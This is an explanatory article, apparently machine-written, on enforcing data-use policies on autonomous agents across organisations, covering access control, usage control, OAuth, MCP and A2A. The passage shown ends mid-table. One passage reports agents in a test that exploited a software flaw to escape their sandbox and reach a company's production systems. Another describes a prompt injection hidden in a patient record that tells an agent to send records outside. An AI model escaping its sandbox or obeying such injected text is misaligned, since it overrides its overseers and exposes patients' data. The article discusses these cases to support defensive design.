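# Accountability for autonomous agents across organisational boundaries: access control, usage control and after-the-fact compensation

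## Why rules are hard to enforce across organisations

Accountability for autonomous agents across organisational boundaries is a problem in computer science and law that arises when one organisation lets another's software use its data or services on certain conditions. The first organisation sets the conditions, but they have to be enforced on a machine the second one owns. Researchers have worked on parts of the problem since at least the early 1990s, under headings such as database security, digital licensing and multi-agent systems (groups of independent programs that interact). Their answers fall into four groups: decide whether to allow an act before the software performs it, keep checking the software while it acts, audit it later and impose penalties or repair, or require it to carry a proof of permission for each act.

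In this field, an agent is software that chooses and carries out actions for a person or organisation, called its principal, without the principal approving each step. Some agents run on language models and others on hand-written rules.

### A hospital and a university

Suppose Hospital H holds the records of 500 patients who have consented to research. It lets an agent belonging to University U read those records for 30 days. H forbids U to share the records with anyone else and requires U to delete every copy when the 30 days end. U is the agent's principal. The agent decides for itself which records to open, what to extract and which other services to call.

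H's conditions form a policy, a set of machine-readable rules about what an agent may, must or must not do. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, is a language for writing such rules. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) calls them permissions, duties and prohibitions. A permission allows an action on an asset, here the 500 records. H is the "assigner", the party that issues the rules, and U is the "assignee". The 30-day limit is a constraint, a comparison between the current date and a fixed date that must be true for the permission to apply.

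H would have to write the deletion rule as an obligation in its own right. In W3C's model, a duty attached to a permission is a precondition, so U would have to fulfil it before reading anything. That works for a fee but not for deletion, which comes last. The field also uses "obligation" in a wider sense, for anything a party must do before, during or after a permitted use.

A policy only describes conduct, so another component has to enforce it. Inside H's network, that component is an enforcement point, which every request must pass through and which can block any request. For example, when a doctor at H asks for a record, the database software checks the doctor's role and then releases the record or refuses. H owns this software, sees all the requests and knows the rules that apply to its staff. Once U's agent has copied a record to U's server, H has less control over the software that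 handles it, sees fewer of the requests for it and knows less about the rules that apply to the people using it.

### What the hospital loses

The first difficulty is that there is no single point at which rules can be enforced across organisations. The survey *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) starts from the premise that nobody can exercise central control over the different agents on the Web. *Norms in Multiagent Systems* (Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2004) argues that a rule-maker can prevent unwanted behaviour only if it has full control over those the rule addresses. The paper treats agents from outside as black boxes, whose goals the rule-maker can neither see nor change.

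H still controls its own server. *Governing Agents on the Web* (Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues, 2023) points out that a server can hide information, redirect requests or reject them, and describes four ways to build a rule-maker from ordinary Web components. H could publish its rules for U's agent to read, which would let H change them at any time but give it no information about the agent's conduct. It could require the agent to fetch a new certificate before each decision, which would give H a history of those decisions and let it withhold the certificate. It could route all traffic through a proxy, an intermediary that reads each message and can alter it. Or it could take part through its own agent, with the same standing as U's, but what it could monitor would then depend on how the other agents behave. The paper's test case, the allocation of donor organs between hospitals, assumes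 that the regulators can see everything the agents do. H cannot assume this, because even a proxy reads only the messages that pass through it and would miss U copying a file from one of its own disks to another.

A monitor that observes only some actions can miss violations. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, give the example of three robots that move between six offices and must not enter an occupied one. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. In the first step, one robot leaves its office by a filmed corridor while the other two enter that office by corridors without cameras. The two that entered have broken the rule, but a monitor that relies on the recorded moves, and on what follows directly from them, reports no violation. Criado and Such therefore have the monitor reconstruct the missing moves. If a camera later films a robot leaving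 the office, for example, the robot must have entered it earlier. In their tests, this noticeably increased the number of violations found. They also mention black markets, where the authorities cannot watch the sale but can detect the laundering of the proceeds. H might likewise miss U's agent sending a record to a company, but later recognise the contents in the company's product. However, H has no map of U's network, whereas the robots' monitor has a complete map of the corridors and possible moves.

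U's agent is also subject to H's policy, data protection law, U's own regulations and perhaps conditions set by individual patients. Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *JustAct*, a framework in which agents justify their acts, give two reasons why no agent can keep a complete list of these rules. First, laws may change weekly, a network's membership daily and descriptions of the data every second. Second, policies can themselves be confidential, so sending every rule to every participant would leak information. For example, a rule that a data processor must show that a named woman consented to the processing of a file of cancer records reveals something about her.

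Rules may conflict even when the agents know all of them. In the vaccination campaign described in the survey by Kampik and colleagues, a patient whose clinic is in one state asks for a vaccination in another, where the eligibility rules and record systems differ. The agents involved may hold inconsistent beliefs about which policy applies. U could easily face a similar conflict. If its research-integrity code requires staff to keep the data behind any published result for ten years, while H requires deletion on day 30, the agent cannot comply with both.

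The survey by Kampik and colleagues sorts rules by what they govern. Policies apply to passive things and services, such as H's database. Preferences guide an agent's own choices on behalf of its user. Norms, the field's general term for prohibitions, permissions and obligations, belong to the organisations that agents join, and an agent may decline to adopt them. Agents also differ in how they handle norms. Some have no notion of a norm, so only an outside mechanism can enforce it. Others weigh it against their goals, the penalty and the chance of getting caught, and a few designs let agents help revise it. The survey lists monitoring and enforcing norms across distributed organisations among the field's open challenges. It predates the widespread use of agents built on language models, and the designs it discusses mostly have explicit beliefs, goals and plans, which makes it easier to say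 what such an agent "knows" about a rule than it would be for many agents in use today.

### Before, during and after

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues note that an enforcer can detect an action when it is about to start, while it is happening or after it has ended. H can first act when it receives a request for a record, by checking that the request comes from U's agent, that the record is one of the 500 and that the 30 days have not run out. Access control is this single decision to allow or refuse the request.

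Suppose a patient withdraws consent on day 12. H can refuse new requests for that record, but stopping U from using the copy it already holds would require a component on U's side that responds to H's signal. On day 31, an auditor may check the recorded actions against the policy. The auditor can be a person, an organisation or another software agent.

Whether permission can be withdrawn during a use depends on whether the policy treats that use as an event or a process. Esterhuyse and colleagues link these two descriptions to the two established kinds of policy, access control and usage control. Under access control, reading a record is an instantaneous event. The agent asks at 10.02 on day 3 and H says yes, so the withdrawal on day 12 affects only later requests. Under usage control, which has its own formal model, the use is a process that begins at 10.02 on day 3 and lasts until the copy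 is gone. Permission must hold throughout, so the withdrawal interrupts a use that was permitted until that day. The choice of description gives H no extra power over U's server, but it determines what counts as a violation. If U's agent goes back to its old copy on day 13, it violates the usage policy but not the access policy.

### Blocking violations or responding to them

Research on normative multi-agent systems, which studies how norms can govern independent programs, distinguishes two ways of giving a rule effect. The first, called regimentation, makes violation impossible. The second leaves violation possible and responds when it happens. *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) traces the distinction to work by Jones and Sergot in 1993. It also reports an earlier division of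 regimentation into two techniques: intercepting the messages an agent sends, and building the rule into the agent itself. H can intercept what reaches its own server, but it cannot build a rule into an agent that U wrote.

Chess shows the difference well. An electronic board that accepts only legal moves regiments the rules, and a player cannot move a rook like a bishop. At a live tournament the player can, and a referee then orders the piece back. The example comes from Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, who also put the relation between the two methods into a formula. Let S be the set of rules, Regiment(S) the rules in S that nobody can break, and Enforce(X) the set X plus further rules for checking on X and reacting to violations. Then

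Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S)),

where the backslash means "without". Whatever the designer cannot regiment comes back with more rules attached.

H's policy has four rules: read only the 500 records, read nothing after day 30, pass nothing on, and delete the records at the end. H's server can regiment the first two, at least for new requests. The other two each need a rule for checking ("the auditor inspects U's logs every week") and a rule for reacting ("if a record has gone to a third party, U must pay"). These rules can fail too, because the auditor may skip an inspection. Another layer of rules could deal with the auditor, and so on, until some layer is regimented or its violations go unpunished. Grossi and colleagues consider one layer enough for electronic institutions, because the designer programs the enforcing agents and can count on them. They acknowledge in a footnote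 that this assumption could lapse if institutions began to hire enforcers from outside. It does not hold between H and U, because neither has reason to trust an enforcer that the other programmed.

Deletion is hard to regiment for a simpler reason, which is that blocking actions cannot make an agent perform one. *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, gives the equivalent example of the duty to return a library book within two weeks. It also describes a middle course, in which the system lets an action go ahead, tests a condition later and undoes the action if the test fails, much as a database rolls back a conflicting update. That would work for an entry U's agent wrote into H's database by mistake, but not for a record that a stranger has read.

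Regimentation has drawbacks even where it is feasible. *Governing Governance* (2017) points to emergencies, such as when a driver has good reason to exceed the speed limit. There could also be good reason to break H's policy if a patient collapsed far from home and the ward treating her needed her record from U at once. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum also point to inconvenience. A courier who waited for every customer to open and approve the parcel would never leave damaged goods behind, but would deliver very few parcels. The advantage of regimentation is certainty. A regimented rule holds whatever the agent wants, whereas a sanction, according to *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024), works by encouraging the agent to comply in future.

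Kampik and colleagues use "enforcement" for preventing violations and "compliance" for checking afterwards, whereas Grossi and colleagues use "enforcement" for the response to a violation. To avoid confusion, "prior enforcement" here means stopping a forbidden action before it takes effect, and "later enforcement" means detecting it afterwards and responding.

### Three meanings of compensation

Suppose U's agent sends 40 of the 500 records to a company that labels medical text. H can respond in several ways, and the literature uses overlapping terms for them.

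H can try to repair the harm by getting the company to delete the files and by warning the 40 patients. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues separate repair from punishment in their format for writing norms. In their example, a hospital system assigns an organ without checking that it suits the recipient. The sanction is a report to the board, while the repair is to halt the assignment, log the incident, wait for the compatibility check and then resume.

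U can also pay the people it has harmed. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum observe that an institution collects the money itself when a fine is only meant to deter, but becomes a mediator between the violator and the victims when the money goes to the victims. If H's contract makes U pay H, the patients whose records leaked may receive nothing.

The third possibility is to punish U by fining it or excluding its agent from H's data, though this would not restore the patients' privacy. Nardin and colleagues distinguish several purposes of punishment. It may deter U and others who hear of it, take away U's means to offend again, or push U to reform its procedures. On the retributive view, it simply responds to the gravity of the act.

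Sources often conflate the three. Esterhuyse and colleagues describe auditors that trigger "compensatory actions to punish", which uses the language of payment for punishment. In W3C's model, a "remedy" is a duty that falls on a party after it infringes a prohibition. Once the party has fulfilled every remedy, the prohibition counts as not infringed. This concerns the status of the rule, so U could count as compliant again by paying a fee while the company kept the 40 files.

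A penalty changes a software agent's conduct only if the agent is designed to respond to penalties. For simpler kinds of agent, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum regard a sanction less as a punishment than as an incentive for the developer to redesign the program. In the example, the sanction therefore has to put pressure on U.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement between the four approaches concerns facts about U that H cannot check for itself. An audit on day 31 is only as reliable as the logs it uses, and U writes those logs. So the approaches first disagree about whether H can obtain records that U could not have altered, or records that show what U left out.

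Someone still has to review the records, even if they are good. H knows its own policy but may not know the other rules that limit the agent. U knows more but is an interested party. An outside auditor may have no right to see the medical data needed to settle the question. Some conditions are also easier for a machine to judge than others. A date is simple, but whether a given use counts as "research" may not be.

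Advocates of prior enforcement and of later enforcement disagree most about irreversible harm. H can let the agent work and check its actions afterwards if the threat of a payment or of losing future access would keep U careful. But if even one leaked diagnosis is unacceptable, H needs a way to block the transfer itself, and must accept the resulting delay and mistaken refusals.

The last dispute is about money. Checks, special hardware and audits must be paid for every working day, even when nothing goes wrong. When something does go wrong, the loss may fall on the patients, H, U or the firm that supplied U's agent, and the policy that the machines exchange does not necessarily specify who bears it.

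## The case for deciding before the agent acts

If H refuses a request for a record, the record stays on H's server. Nobody has to establish later who leaked it, show that the leak broke the policy or decide how much compensation is owed. This is the main argument for prior enforcement, and it is strongest where harm is irreversible. U could repay money that its agent spent by mistake, but no payment would make a patient's HIV diagnosis secret again. Refusal also works even if U keeps no logs, cannot pay a fine or is outside the jurisdiction of H's courts.

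Agents can also find routes that nobody foresaw. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an article from a project that develops identity software for agents, describes a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in which agents had to solve a security benchmark. They exploited an unknown software flaw to escape their sandbox (a closed test environment), gained internet access and reached the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face, looking for anything that would help. The article attributes this to permissions that covered the agent in general when they should have covered only the task. That explains at most part of the case, because an agent that exploits a software flaw bypasses the permission system. The sandbox was also a preventive measure, and it failed. Prevention therefore requires both narrow permissions and a check that no request can avoid.

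### From a table of rights to rules about attributes

An access matrix is a table of who may do what. Each row stands for a user or program, each column for an object such as a file, and each cell lists the rights that the one has over the other. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), treats the table as a set A of triples. A program p may carry out an operation that requires right r over object o if and only if

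⟨p, o, r⟩ ∈ A.

H would enter 500 triples in the table, each giving U's agent the right to read one record. H would not have to list what it forbids, because the agent has only the rights in the table. This follows the principle of least privilege, a rule from the 1970s that every user and program should have only the access its work requires.

In Schneider's version, only a party with a control right over an object can grant or remove other parties' rights to it. Whoever creates an object receives that control right. U's agent therefore cannot add a company to H's table. But when the agent saves record 217 on U's server, it creates a new object, and U has the control right over that copy.

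A table with one entry per record is also laborious to maintain. Someone at H would have to remove 500 entries on day 31, and one more each time a patient withdrew consent. Attribute-based access control replaces the entries with a rule about the properties of the requester, the action, the object and the circumstances. H's rule could be:

permit if organisation(agent) = U and action = read and consent(record) = yes and date ≤ day 30.

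The permission now expires without anyone editing it, and a withdrawal changes a single value in H's consent register. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, lists an attribute-based standard called Next Generation Access Control among the candidates for controlling agents. The standard represents users, objects and their attributes as a graph and can update policies in response to events. The weakness of attribute-based rules is that they depend on the attributes being right. If a clerk enters a withdrawal of consent a week late, H's server will keep releasing the record until then.

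### The path of one request

The Extensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML), a standard for writing and evaluating such rules, divides the work among several components. The enforcement point holds the request while a decision point decides whether to allow it. An information point looks up missing facts, and H's staff write the policy at an administration point. Suppose U's agent asks for record 217 at 10.02 on day 3.

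1. The request reaches H's enforcement point, which checks the agent's credentials.
2. The enforcement point sends the decision point a description of the request: U's agent, read, record 217, day 3.
3. The decision point finds the rule on research access. The rule mentions consent and the request does not, so the information point looks up the patient in H's consent register.
4. All four conditions are true, so the decision point returns "permit". It can attach an obligation, such as an instruction to log the read.
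5. The enforcement point carries out the obligation and releases the record.

On day 31, the same request would fail the date condition and the decision point would return "deny". XACML also covers cases where no rule applies or the decision point cannot reach a decision, perhaps because the consent register is offline, and H has to choose a default for them. Refusing protects the patients but halts the research until someone repairs the register.

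Every fact in this decision comes from H's own systems except the agent's identity, for which H depends on U.

### Carrying permission between organisations

Organisations commonly handle this with OAuth, a family of standards for giving software limited access without giving it a password. An authorisation server issues an access token, which the agent attaches to its requests. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply OAuth to agents built on language models. It is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. According to its IETF status page, a working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor.

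Under the draft, a token can identify the agent, the person or system it acts for, the server that should accept the token and the scope of access. H's server must check both identities. It could allow a read on behalf of a researcher in the study and refuse the same agent when it acts for someone else at U.

U and H run separate authorisation servers, so an agent can't use a token from U directly at H. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to connect the two. U's agent first exchanges its token at U's server for a signed grant. It then presents the grant to H's server, which issues a token for H's records. H decides what that token covers but has to trust U's server to identify the agent correctly. In August 2026, the specification was close to becoming a standard and was in the queue for final editing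 before publication.

Agents also pass work to one another. U's agent might ask a second agent to extract blood values from the records, and the second might ask a third to convert the units. Let A₀ be the set of actions that H permits to U's agent, and let A₁ and A₂ be the sets for the second and third agents. Authority narrows along the chain if

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂,

which means that no agent can do anything that the one before it could not. The first might have 500 records for 30 days, the second 20 records for an hour and the third no records at all, only a list of numbers.

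Transaction tokens provide some of this narrowing within one organisation. A service exchanges the access token for a short-lived token that is valid for one transaction with fixed details. Kasselman and colleagues explain that an attacker who finds an ordinary access token in a log file could use it to start a new transaction, whereas a transaction token is useless outside its original transaction.

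Delegation chains that cross organisations are harder to handle. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing tokens were designed for a single trust domain and a small number of handovers, and do not adequately express or limit authority that agents pass on repeatedly. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a record of each handover to the token, which the receiving server could verify cryptographically. H could then see that the request came from a third agent and trace its authority back to U. Both texts are drafts, and H could not yet expect U's software to support them.

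### What the current agent protocols require

H would probably make its records available through an existing protocol. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents assign tasks to one another.

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the maintainers' roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) schedules the next release for 30 March 2027. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the part of the specification that covers permissions, makes authorisation optional. Servers that offer it over the web should follow the draft OAuth 2.1 standard. The agent must then attach a token to every request, and H's server must check that the token was meant for that server. The server must not accept or pass on tokens for other services.

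If the token's scope is too narrow for a request, H's server should refuse the request and list the scope the agent needs. The agent can then apply for a new token that combines this scope with the scopes it requested before. The agent can therefore start with very little access, but its access tends to grow as the work proceeds. H's authorisation server has to decide when to stop granting more.

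The maintainers acknowledge a larger gap in a post about the August 2026 roadmap for the Model Context Protocol (2026). Authorisation still assumes that a person approves access in a browser, but many agents now run in data centres on behalf of someone who is not present, or give work to sub-agents that should have less authority than they do. The maintainers plan a standard way for servers to recognise such agents. According to the later version of the roadmap, many servers meanwhile rely on long-lived tokens and on keys that users paste in by hand. If U's agent used such a key, anyone who copied it could make the same requests.

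A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and version 1.0.1 in May. AGNTCY reports that A2A requires an authorisation check on every operation and allows an agent to pause a task to ask for permission. In a chain of agents, the request can pass up to a person who can decide. By design, the protocol does not specify what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone can revoke it. The current working draft adds that a pause is not itself a permission, and that agents may not assume a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages in the same task. H and U would have to agree on these points themselves. Otherwise, U's software might treat an approval to read one record as an approval for the whole study.

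NIST's first project will not fill this gap, because Booth and colleagues plan to concentrate on agents within an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over them, and to leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. U is a known partner, but its agent is outside H's enterprise. Galluzzo (2026), one of the concept paper's writers, reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an outline for a conference talk, that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

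### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect token system could not enforce H's whole policy. Schneider examined monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. These include firewalls and most enforcement mechanisms in operating systems. Such a monitor can base its decision only on what the program has done so far and what it is about to do, not on what the program will do later or might have done instead.

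Let σ be an execution, meaning the sequence of steps in one run of a program, and let OK(σ) mean that the run complies with the policy. Schneider derived three conditions that a policy must meet if a monitor is to enforce it:

- Each execution must be acceptable or unacceptable on its own, without comparison to other possible executions.
- If a finite beginning τ is unacceptable, no continuation can make it acceptable: if OK(τ) is false, then OK(τσ) is false for every σ.
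- Every unacceptable execution must become unacceptable after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three is a safety property, a rule that some bad thing never happens. Schneider showed that no monitor of this kind can enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

The rule "Never read record 501" meets the conditions because the monitor can stop the agent when it requests the record, and nothing the agent does later could make the read acceptable. The rule "Delete the records eventually" does not, because however long the agent has waited, it might still delete them tomorrow, so the monitor can never identify a violation.

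H's actual rule has a deadline, which makes it a safety property. It is violated if a copy is still on U's disk at the end of day 30. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because, as Schneider had already noted, a monitor can stop a program but not the passage of time. Being a safety property is necessary for enforcement but not sufficient. Basin, Jugé and colleagues built this into the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock.

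They compare two rules. One forbids any login for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by blocking logins until that time has passed. The other requires a delivery within three time units of a request. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the program has not yet broken the rule, so the monitor must let it continue. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent a tick. If "request" stands for reading a record, "delivery" for deleting it and each tick for a day, this is H's problem with a shorter deadline. Shutting down U's agent on day 30 would not help, because the files would remain on the disk. A more powerful mechanism could delete the files itself, but H would need to have it running on U's machine.

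The ban on sharing records raises another difficulty. Schneider gives the example of a monitor that blocks all messages from a program once it has read a file. H could enforce such a rule on an agent running on its own server. This would stop leaks through any channel the monitor covers, but it would also stop the agent from reporting how many patients had recovered. H instead wants a rule that no message reveals anything about a patient's record. To enforce that rule, the monitor would have to know whether a message would have been different if the record had been different, which means comparing the actual execution with others that never took place. The rule H wants therefore fails the first condition.

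A monitor can always enforce a stricter rule that includes the one H wants, but it will also block harmless actions. Schneider points out that in the extreme case the stricter rule permits nothing. He also warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule holds only if its definition of "send" includes them all.

### Authorised agents that someone misleads

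An agent can also do harm without exceeding its permissions. Security researchers call a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority a "confused deputy". In the original example, a compiler was allowed to write to a system directory that also contained the billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

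MCP's token rules address one form of this problem. Suppose U's agent also uses a transcription service and gives it a token. If H's server accepted any valid token, the service could present that token to H and read patient records. MCP prevents this by requiring H's server to reject tokens meant for other services. According to *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026), the July 2026 revision turned lessons from confused-deputy failures into firm requirements.

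The rules do not protect an agent from misleading text. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read. A scanned letter in record 217 might contain an instruction to collect every record that mentions a certain employer and send them to an outside address. H's server would permit each read, because the agent, the records and the date all satisfy the policy. Kasselman and colleagues require developers to keep credentials away from the language model, so that an attacker cannot make the model reveal them. This prevents theft of the token but not its misuse, since the software around the model still uses the token to carry out the model's requests.

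A further defence is to check each tool call, which is the model's request to run a function such as sending an email. In AGNTCY's identity service, administrators write rules that name the tools an agent may or may not use. They mark each rule "allow" or "deny" and can also require a person's approval. The service evaluates the policy at each call, so a change can take effect at the next call without a new token. If U allowed its agent to read records but denied it every tool that can send data outside U, the instruction in the letter would have no effect, even if the model tried to follow it.

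The check is coarse, however. A rule that refers only to the name of an email tool cannot distinguish a summary sent to a colleague from 40 records sent to a stranger. AGNTCY acknowledges that no server can check a call against the purpose of the task, because the purpose exists only as ordinary prose. A2A messages have no field for the operation, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the text. AGNTCY suggests that the calling agent could declare what it intends to do, provided the declaration can only reduce its permissions. The policy also attaches to the calling agent's service, so U's administrators would write it and H would have to trust them.

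To judge such a check, H would need to know how many attacks it stops and how many legitimate tasks it blocks. AGNTCY's article reports neither figure because it describes a design, not a trial. Either figure alone would be misleading. For example, a policy that denies every tool stops every attack of this kind, but it also blocks every legitimate task that needs a tool.

### Asking a person

Where a rule is too coarse, the system can refer the decision to a person. Kasselman and colleagues require the authorisation server to issue a permission that other systems can verify, so a click in the agent's own window is not enough. The server can, for example, seek approval by sending a request to the user's phone through a protocol from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity. In AGNTCY's version, the phone shows which agent is making the call, which agent or service it is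 trying to reach and which tool it would use.

These measures make an approval hard to forge, but they don't ensure that anyone reads the request. If U's agent asked before each of 500 reads, the researcher would probably soon approve requests without reading them, and might approve one to send data outside U. A2A's default makes this worse because an approval does not automatically extend to later messages. Broader approvals would mean fewer interruptions but leave more decisions to the agent. AGNTCY argues that the person needs to see both the original objective and the specific action, because neither is enough on its own to judge the request. U could reasonably let automatic rules handle routine reads and request approval only for rare actions, such as any transfer to an outside address.

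A person can also handle a case the rules don't cover, such as a medical emergency, but only if they answer in time. Otherwise, staff need an emergency override, which relies on someone checking its use afterwards.

### Records that have already left

The most serious limit on prior enforcement is that it controls only requests to H, and U needs to request each record only once. After the agent saves record 217 at U, a second agent there can open the copy without a token. Narrower tokens do not prevent this, because they too apply only to requests to H.

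H could respond by keeping the records on its own server and returning only answers to questions from U's agent, such as how many patients over 60 had a certain complication. U would then have no records to delete or pass on, and every use of the records would go through H's enforcement point.

The answers could still reveal somebody's diagnosis, for instance if U's agent asked how many patients over 60 in one village had one rare disease and the count was one. H would therefore need a stricter rule than it wants, such as refusing any count below ten, which would also block some useful results. H would also have to pay for the computing. Some research cannot work this way, for instance if U needs to combine the records with data that it may not send to H. The copies then have to go to U, and H can prevent misuse only with a mechanism that operates on U's machines for as long as the copies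 exist.

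## The case for control that lasts as long as the use

Usage control requires permission to hold for as long as U keeps the data, because the facts that justify it can change. A patient may withdraw consent, a researcher may leave the study, or U may replace the model that runs its agent.

Park and Sandhu (2004) set out the field's standard model in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*. They argued that thirty years of work on access control had produced many separate extensions with no common basis. Digital licensing, for instance, had developed its own ways to control the use of a song on the buyer's computer, with little influence from research on access control. Their model covers both access control and digital licensing. UCON is short for "usage control", and ABC stands for authorisations, obligations and conditions.

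### Three kinds of test

Every use involves a subject (such as U's agent), an object (such as record 217) and a right (such as reading). Subjects and objects have attributes, as in attribute-based access control.

An authorisation tests these attributes. An obligation tests whether someone, not necessarily the requester, has done a required act. In one of Park and Sandhu's hospital examples, a doctor may operate only after the patient has agreed to a consent form. A condition tests the surroundings, such as the time of day, the location or whether the system is under attack.

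A designer can often express the same rule in several ways. Park and Sandhu give three versions of the rule that a junior doctor may operate only when a senior doctor is present. It can be a condition that compares the clock with the duty roster, an obligation on a senior doctor to agree to be available, or an authorisation that treats the senior doctors on duty as an attribute of the junior one. H could likewise treat consent as an attribute of the record or as an act that the patient must perform.

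Each test can run before the use, during it or both. The use can also change the attributes. If a reader pays for an e-book from a prepaid account, the purchase reduces the balance, which may rule out the next purchase. Park and Sandhu call such attributes mutable. An immutable attribute changes only when an administrator changes it. A patient's consent status may change on day 12, but it is immutable in this sense because H's staff change it and the agent's reading does not.

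### Sixteen basic models

Park and Sandhu classify policies by the kind of test, when it happens and when the system updates attributes. In their notation, "pre" marks a test before use and "on" marks a test during use.

| Test | 0: no update | 1: update before use | 2: update during use | 3: update after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| preA (authorisation before use) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| onA (authorisation during use) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
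| preB (obligation before use) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| onB (obligation during use) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| preC (condition before use) | yes | no | no | no |
| onC (condition during use) | yes | no | no | no |

Each "yes" is a basic model. There are seven for authorisations, seven for obligations and two for conditions.

Six of the eight "no" cells are in the rows for conditions, because testing a condition by definition cannot change an attribute. Reading the clock, for example, changes nothing about the agent or the record. The other two, preA2 and preB2, are marked "no" because they are of little practical use. If the only test comes before the use, an update during the use can affect only later requests, so the system might as well make it afterwards. Park and Sandhu's example is a music library that charges members a dollar an hour and adds up the time when each track ends. A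 later formal version of the model includes preA2 and preB2 for generality.

Most real policies combine several basic models. One of Park and Sandhu's examples gives day-shift and night-shift workers access only during their own hours. The system checks the time when a worker requests access and keeps checking it during use, so permitted use stops when the shift ends. This combination is called preC0onC0. H's 30-day limit has the same form, and H's consent rule combines preA0 with onA0.

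### The formulas for allowing and stopping

For authorisation before use, the formula is

allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r).

Here s is the subject, o the object and r the right. ATT(s) and ATT(o) are the attributes of s and o. The test preA takes these attributes and the right, and returns true or false. The expression allowed(s, o, r) means that s may exercise r on o.

The arrow ⇒ means "implies". If U's agent has permission to read record 217, it has passed the test. The test is necessary but not sufficient, so an agent that passes may still not get permission. Park and Sandhu defined it this way so that designers could add further tests, such as H's date limit.

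For authorisation during use, the model grants every request without a test at the start, which is why designers usually combine it with preA. Its formula states when the use must end:

stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r).

Here onA is the test during use, ¬ means "not", and the arrow is read from right to left. If the test fails, the system withdraws the right and ends the use. For H, onA would be the test consent(o) = yes. In theory the condition must hold at every moment, but a real system checks it at intervals or after certain events.

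Park and Sandhu illustrate this with an object that only ten people may use at once. When an eleventh person asks for access, the system grants it without any test, adds the newcomer's start time to a list and raises the user count to eleven. The ongoing test now fails for whoever has the earliest start time, so the system ends that person's use, removes the entry and lowers the count to ten. Because the system updates attributes before and after the use, this is model onA13. If the system instead ended the session that had been idle longest, it would also have to record activity during the use.

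Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues (2005), in *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, restated the model in temporal logic, which describes how truth changes over a sequence of states. Each use is in one of six states: initial, requesting, denied, accessing, revoked or ended. The formula for a test before use becomes

permitaccess(s, o, r) → ◆(tryaccess(s, o, r) ∧ p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ),

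where tryaccess is the request, permitaccess is the system's approval, p₁ to pₙ are the tests, ∧ means "and", and ◆ means "at some earlier moment". The tests must have been true when the request arrived. They need not still be true when the system approves it. If U's agent asks at 10.02, the patient withdraws at 10.03 and the system approves at 10.05, the formula is satisfied.

Zhang and colleagues considered stricter versions, in which the tests must hold at approval or throughout the wait. They chose the loosest version partly because of payments. For example, a reader with exactly ten dollars can afford a ten-dollar book, but the test "has at least ten dollars" fails once the system deducts the price. H has no such reason to be lenient about consent, and an ongoing test would end the use soon after 10.05 anyway.

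### Twenty withdrawals on day 12

Suppose U's agent has copied all 500 records and 20 patients withdraw consent at the end of day 12. If H checked consent only when it released the records, those patients' 20 records remain usable until the end of day 30. That is 20 × 18 = 360 record-days, where a record-day is one record usable for one day without consent.

Now suppose a monitor on U's server queries H every hour for the list of patients who have withdrawn, and blocks the copies of their records. Each record then stays usable for at most one hour after the patient withdraws. The total is at most 20 record-hours, which is less than one record-day. The monitor needs only one query an hour for the whole list, or 720 in 30 days.

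This calculation assumes that H's register is up to date and that the block takes effect at once. If n patients withdraw, the total time for which their records remain usable is at most

n × (e + i + d),

where e is the time until H enters the withdrawal, i the interval between checks and d the delay before the block takes effect. If a clerk takes a week to enter the 20 withdrawals, e is seven days and the total can exceed 140 record-days. Checking every second would barely reduce it, so H should first speed up the clerk's work.

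### Old information and simultaneous requests

Park and Sandhu acknowledged that attributes need a trusted and timely source, but left system builders to provide one. Zhang and colleagues assumed that every update happens instantly. In practice, programs often store the result of a check to save time, and use old information until they check again.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, tested the Eclipse connector, open-source software for exchanging data under machine-readable agreements. They revoked an agreement on a test installation and counted the requests that a client still allowed afterwards.

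| How the client checks | First refusal after revocation | Requests allowed after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 34 milliseconds | 0 |
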